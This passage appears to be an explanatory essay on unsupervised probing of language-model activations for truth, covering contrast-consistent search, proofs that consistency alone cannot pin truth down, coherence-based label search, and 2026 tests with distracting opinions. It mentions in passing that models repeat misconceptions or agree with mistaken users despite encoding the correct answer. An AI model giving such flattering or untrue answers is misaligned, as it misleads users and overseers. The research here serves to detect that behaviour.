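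Uncertainty can make a dangerous grounding safe without making it useful. Suppose half the extractors in an ensemble have swapped pedestrians and red lights, and the ambulance stops whenever the extractors disagree about the emergency rule. It then stops for a lone pedestrian, but it also waits at every red light with nobody crossing, just like the model that merged everything into "pedestrian". If all the extractors share this wrong grounding, they agree, and the ambulance does not stop for the pedestrian.

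Averaging can also erase the information needed for renaming. An extractor that consistently swaps 1 and 2 still distinguishes them, so one annotated image is enough to correct it. After orbit-averaging, it gives 1 and 2 equal probability for images of either digit, and no label can separate them. An engineer who reports averaged concepts should therefore keep the original outputs.

The uncertainty also helps in choosing which concepts to annotate. Marconato and colleagues report that annotating the concepts BEARS is least certain about improves a model with fewer annotations than choosing concepts by an ordinary model's uncertainty, because ordinary models are often confident about wrong concepts. In the ambulance example, the extractors disagree about lone pedestrians and lone red lights. If swapping the two is the only fault, one annotated image of a lone pedestrian shows which extractors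 need their outputs swapped.

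## A case from language models: finding truth from consistency alone

Large language models pose the same problem, though they aren't built from concepts and rules. A model trained to predict text can repeat a popular misconception or agree with a mistaken user even when its *activations*, the numbers it computes internally, contain enough information to answer correctly. Researchers would like to read that information directly, especially for questions whose answers people can't check. The concept is whether a statement is true, and the extractor is a small classifier that takes the activations as input. The only rule is that a statement and its negation have opposite truth values, which makes this the exclusive-or task with a label that is always 1.

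### Contrast-consistent search

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, December 2022) proposed a method called contrast-consistent search. It turns each yes-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", into two texts, x⁺ ending in "Yes" and x⁻ ending in "No". It runs both through the language model and records the activations φ at the last word. It then subtracts the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from the activation of each "Yes" text, and does the same for "No", because otherwise the easiest difference to find would be the final word.

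A *linear probe* turns the result into a probability that the text is true. It takes a weighted sum of the activations, adds a constant b and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

p(x) = σ(θ·φ(x) + b)

Training uses no answers. It adjusts θ and b to minimise

L = average over questions of [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add to one. A probe that always gave 0.5 would also make this term zero, so the second term pushes the smaller probability towards zero. The predicted answer is "yes" when the average of p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻) is above 0.5.

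Across ten data sets and five models, the probes were right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and 83.7% for a probe trained on the correct answers. In one test, the researchers put absurd question-and-answer pairs before each question. The accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9% when it was asked directly, while the accuracy of the probe on its activations went from 82.1% to 83.8%.

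### Swapping true and false

Suppose we replace p with 1 − p everywhere, so that the probe labels every truth false and every falsehood true. The first term becomes [(1 − p(x⁺)) − p(x⁻)]², which has the same value as before. If the probe is consistent, then 1 − p(x⁺) equals p(x⁻) and 1 − p(x⁻) equals p(x⁺), so the second term compares the same two values and does not change either. Reversing the signs of θ and b makes this swap in any linear probe.

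Burns and colleagues acknowledge this and report the accuracy of whichever of the two readings does better on the test questions. That score can't fall below 50%, and choosing the reading requires labels. If the swap were the only ambiguity, one trusted answer, or several if the probe makes mistakes, would be enough to identify the right reading, as with a flipped bit reader.

They also describe a way to tell the "true" side from the "false" side without labels. If the probe puts two statements on opposite sides, one is true and the other false. Joining them with "and" gives a false statement, so the side where the probe puts it is the "false" side.

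### One label fixes one answer

The ambiguity is much larger than a swap. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can reach a loss of zero. Let h(q) be 1 or 0 for each question q, by any rule, and set p(x⁺) = h(q) and p(x⁻) = 1 − h(q). The two probabilities add to one and the smaller is zero, so the loss is zero.

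Each probe in this table has zero loss on all four questions.

| What the probe tracks | Are cats mammals? | Is 22 + 59 = 237? | Is the sun a planet? | Are cats reptiles? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | yes | no | no | no |
| Falsehood | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Whether the question mentions an animal | yes | no | no | yes |
| Whether the question contains a number | no | yes | no | no |

Four questions allow 2⁴ = 16 such rows, and N questions allow 2^N. A trusted "yes" to the first question removes half of them, including falsehood, but leaves the animal detector, which also answers the next two questions correctly. Trusted answers to k questions leave 2^(N−k) rows, so under this loss a trusted answer to one question does not constrain the answer to any other.

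A second theorem covers probes that are less than certain. Suppose a probe gives 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.2 to "No" for one question. Flipping the probe on that question alone gives 0.1 and 0.8, which reverses the answer. The first term of the loss is 0.01 either way. The second falls from 0.04 to 0.01, but only because the original loss rewards probabilities near 0 and ignores those near 1. Farquhar and colleagues correct this bias by using the smallest of p(x⁺), p(x⁻), 1 − p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻) in the second term. Flipping the answers to any set of questions then leaves the loss unchanged.

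Rules about "and" and "or" do not remove this freedom. They exclude the wholesale swap described above, but if the basic questions are logically independent, any set of answers to them extends consistently to every combined statement. Each set of answers is one row of a truth table, and logic alone does not determine which row is correct.

### What the probes found

The theorems establish which probes are possible, but training might still find one that tracks truth. Farquhar and colleagues tested this by adding a distraction to the questions, training probes from 50 random starting points for each method, and checking what the probes learned.

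In the simplest experiment, the questions asked whether a film review was positive or negative, and the researchers randomly added either "Banana" or "Shed" to the end of each text. With Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, accuracy on the reviews dropped to chance level, 50%. Many of the contrast-consistent probes identified the added word with 100% accuracy. Principal component analysis (PCA) and clustering, two standard methods with no consistency term, also identified the word.

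Next, they inserted the opinion of a character called Alice ("Alice thinks it is positive"), again chosen at random. The probes predicted her opinion and failed to predict the review's sentiment. One mention of her opinion was enough to cause this in two of the three language models, while the third, which had been tuned to follow instructions, needed about five. Farquhar and colleagues caution that the probes may not represent Alice's opinion, since a probe that detects whether "positive" or "negative" appears twice would get the same scores.

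The third experiment comes closest to a question-by-question flip. Alice sorted texts by topic and gave the wrong answer whenever the topic was a company, because she disliked capitalism. Nearly half of the contrast-consistent probes on Chinchilla followed her answers, so they were wrong about companies and fairly accurate about everything else. Such a probe would have passed a check against a trusted answer about an album or an animal. PCA and clustering mostly still gave the correct topic.

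### Two defences of the probe

A linear probe cannot compute every feature of a question, so it might exclude most of the 2^N assignments. How many it excludes depends on the number of questions. If the activations have at least twice as many dimensions as there are questions, and no accidental alignments, a linear probe can reproduce every assignment except "yes" to everything and "no" to everything. Subtracting the averages excludes those two, because the probe's totals before squeezing then average b over the "Yes" texts and also over the "No" texts. Answering "yes" to everything would need a positive average over the "Yes" texts and a negative one over the "No" texts.

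Burns and colleagues found that the method often worked with very few questions, sometimes with just one. With so few questions, linearity rules out almost nothing, so something else must have favoured truth. They attribute this to truth being *salient*, meaning that it accounts for much of the difference between the two texts' activations. In support, they showed that PCA, which finds the direction of greatest variation, reached 70.1% accuracy, against 71.2% for their own method.

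The same comparison is evidence against the consistency loss, which adds only about one percentage point. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out a hidden assumption that knowledge is the most salient feature left once the difference between "Yes" and "No" is removed. This assumption failed in the experiments with Alice. The paper's remedy is to group similar texts and subtract the averages within each group. If one group contains all the "Banana" texts, a linear probe can no longer answer "yes" to all of them, for the reason given above.

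Burns has also suggested that a model contains only a few features that behave like truth, so people could list them and pick the right one. Farquhar and colleagues doubt this, because representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people helps a model predict internet text. In principle, ten well-chosen yes-or-no questions could separate 1,024 candidates, but someone has to know the answers. "True" and "what well-informed people believe" agree on every question that well-informed people can answer correctly, and differ on the questions for which we wanted the probe.

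### Letting the language model choose the labels

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, offer a method called internal coherence maximisation as an answer to Farquhar and colleagues. Instead of training a probe, it searches for a set of true-or-false labels with a high score:

U = α · Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labels) − (number of contradictions)

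Here P is the probability the pretrained model gives a label after reading the other labelled examples, and α balances the two parts. The search begins with eight randomly labelled examples and adds or revises one label at a time. It repairs contradictions as they arise and keeps any change that raises the score. It also keeps some changes that lower the score, but does so less often as it goes on.

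The table gives accuracy in per cent. The figures for contrast-consistent search use the better of the two readings and the best layer of the network.

| Task | Contrast-consistent search | Coherence maximisation | Training on labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a maths problem correct? (GSM8K) | 67.0 | 77.0 | 78.1 (correct labels) |
| Is this answer true, where many people believe a myth? (TruthfulQA) | 63.0 | 90.9 | 92.0 (correct labels) |
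| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? (Alpaca) | 53.0 | 68.0 | 65.5 (one human label each) |

An example from Wen and colleagues shows what breaks the symmetry. It has four claims: that lying is more harmless than honesty, that hacking software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and the reverse of each. Exactly one claim in each pair must be true, which leaves four of the 16 possible labellings.

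| Labels for the four claims | Do the labels follow one idea? | Does "True" have its usual meaning? |
|---|---|---|
| False, True, False, True | yes | yes |
| True, False, True, False | yes | no |
| False, True, True, False | no | for the first pair only |
| True, False, False, True | no | for the second pair only |

The last two labellings flip one question and not the other. They score badly because the labels for one question don't help the model predict the labels for the other. The second labelling, which swaps every label, scores worse than the correct one because the model was pretrained on many texts containing the word "True", which makes "True" a more probable label for "honesty is more harmless than lying". A probe cannot rule out the swap this way because its outputs have no names. The swap also conflicts with the rule for the maths problems. Two different answers can both be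 false but cannot both be true, so swapping the labels on two false answers breaks the rule.

### Does this favour truth?

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, use the pretrained model to supply the missing supervision. They define the coherence of a set of answers as its joint probability, which is the probability of the first answer, times that of the second given the first, and so on. They prove that, among methods that penalise answers for low joint probability, the prior closest to the process that generates the correct answers gives the best worst-case guarantee. A pretrained model is the best available approximation to that process, but it may not be a good one for every question.

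Choosing answers for their coherence can favour popular answers over expert ones. Suppose a model gives the popular and expert answers to a question equal probability and, after seeing one kind of answer, gives a probability of 0.9 to the same kind on the next question. Two popular answers then have a joint probability of 0.45, as do two expert answers, and each mixture has 0.05. Coherence makes the mixtures unlikely but leaves the two matching pairs equally probable. If the model initially gives the popular answer 0.6 and the expert answer 0.4, the popular pair has a joint probability of 0.54 and the expert pair 0.36.

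Wen and colleagues tested the method on a case where it had to fail. They defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun. No pretrained model could guess this preference, and the method did no better than chance. They conclude that the method can elicit only concepts already salient to the model, and that people must still check whether a model interprets its instructions as intended.

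TruthfulQA looks like the best evidence on the other side, because its wrong answers are popular ones, but Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues point out in *eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* that its consistency check used the answer key. If two answers to a question had the same correct label, the check required the model to give them the same label. For example, one question asks for the biggest European city that does not host its national government, and the data set lists four wrong answers: London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg. The check allows only "all true" or "all false", so a model that is sure one of them is false will label the others false too. This leak probably doesn't explain the whole result, since Wen and colleagues found that accuracy was only moderately lower without any consistency check.

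Shrivastava and colleagues also found that much simpler methods come close. Showing the model a few examples with random labels closed 53–93% of the gap between asking it directly and giving it many correctly labelled examples. Random labels don't indicate which answers are true, so the model must already be able to use the word "True", and the examples mainly specify the task. When Shrivastava and colleagues ran the published code on Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%. They had confirmed their settings with Wen and colleagues, and other researchers reported similar problems.

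### Harder tests in 2026

The benchmarks above contain no strong rival to truth. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, built data sets that do contain one, and used them to test probes and prompting methods with Llama 3.1 models. They did not run coherence maximisation itself, but they included a related method that needs less computation and reuses the model's own predictions as examples.

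When they added a character who agreed with a randomly chosen solution to a maths problem, most methods lost more than ten percentage points. Most lost less than five points with extra punctuation and less than two with a change of tense. They suggest that the damage depends on how salient the distraction is.

Two other data sets contained rival concepts that nobody had added on purpose. When the question was whether political statements were factually correct, all the methods except one family of combined probes gave answers that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. When the question was whether comments were sexually explicit, nearly all the methods gave answers that matched toxicity at least as closely as explicitness. The prompt named the intended concept each time, so naming a concept that the model understands does not guarantee that a method will find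 it.

Uneven training data caused further problems. In one task, the probes had to rank safe computer commands above malicious ones after training on sets that were 99% or 100% safe. No method scored above 0.75, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, except a probe trained with labels on an easier task, which scored 0.87 on the larger model and 0.67 on the smaller. On the maths problems, training only on correct solutions hurt the contrast-consistent probes, as one would expect because the method subtracts the averages. Training only on incorrect solutions did not hurt them, which surprised the researchers.

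Canavan and colleagues also mixed maths solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer, and the methods were about as confident on the opinions as on the maths. Combining several probes, or adding labelled data from an easier task, helped in some cases but solved none of the three problems. For the fully unsupervised probes, they too used the labels to decide which side meant "true", so the scores measure the probes after any swap of true and false has been corrected.

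### Which uses tolerate a swap

Whether such a probe is good enough depends on what people use its answers for, just as whether an unintended meaning is harmless depends on the later rule that uses it.

| Use | True and false swapped throughout | Some questions flipped | Probe tracks another person's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the model treat a question and its paraphrase alike? | right | wrong if only one is flipped | describes that person |
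| Does the model accept two rival claims at once? | wrong | sometimes wrong | describes that person |
| Does the model's output contradict what it encodes? | reversed | wrong on the flipped questions | detects disagreement with that person |
| Which answer should we believe? | the opposite one | wrong on the flipped questions | wrong whenever that person is |

Only the first use is safe under a swap, because it depends on whether two answers match. Some other ways of detecting contradictions can fail. Suppose a model accepts both "the car was red" and "the car was blue". A swapped probe labels both statements false, which is possible for a green car, so the contradiction goes undetected. Checking a statement against its negation is safe under every error in the table, but it reveals little, because training has already pushed the probe to give them opposite answers.

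A swap is the easiest of these errors to repair, since a handful of known answers is enough to reveal it. To rule out another person's opinion, we need questions on which we know that person is wrong. We can write such questions for any opinion we think of, such as a user's stated view or a party's position, but not for errors that everybody shares. The data sets of Canavan and colleagues include such questions for several opinions. Canavan and colleagues warn that failures involving shared errors may go unnoticed until they do serious damage, because the method is most useful where we have no correct answers to test it against.

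An engineer who relies on consistency alone can report only whether the model's answers to two versions of a question differ, just as the exclusive-or model outputs only whether two bits differ. Swapping true and false doesn't change that report, as long as the probe treats both versions of the question the same way.
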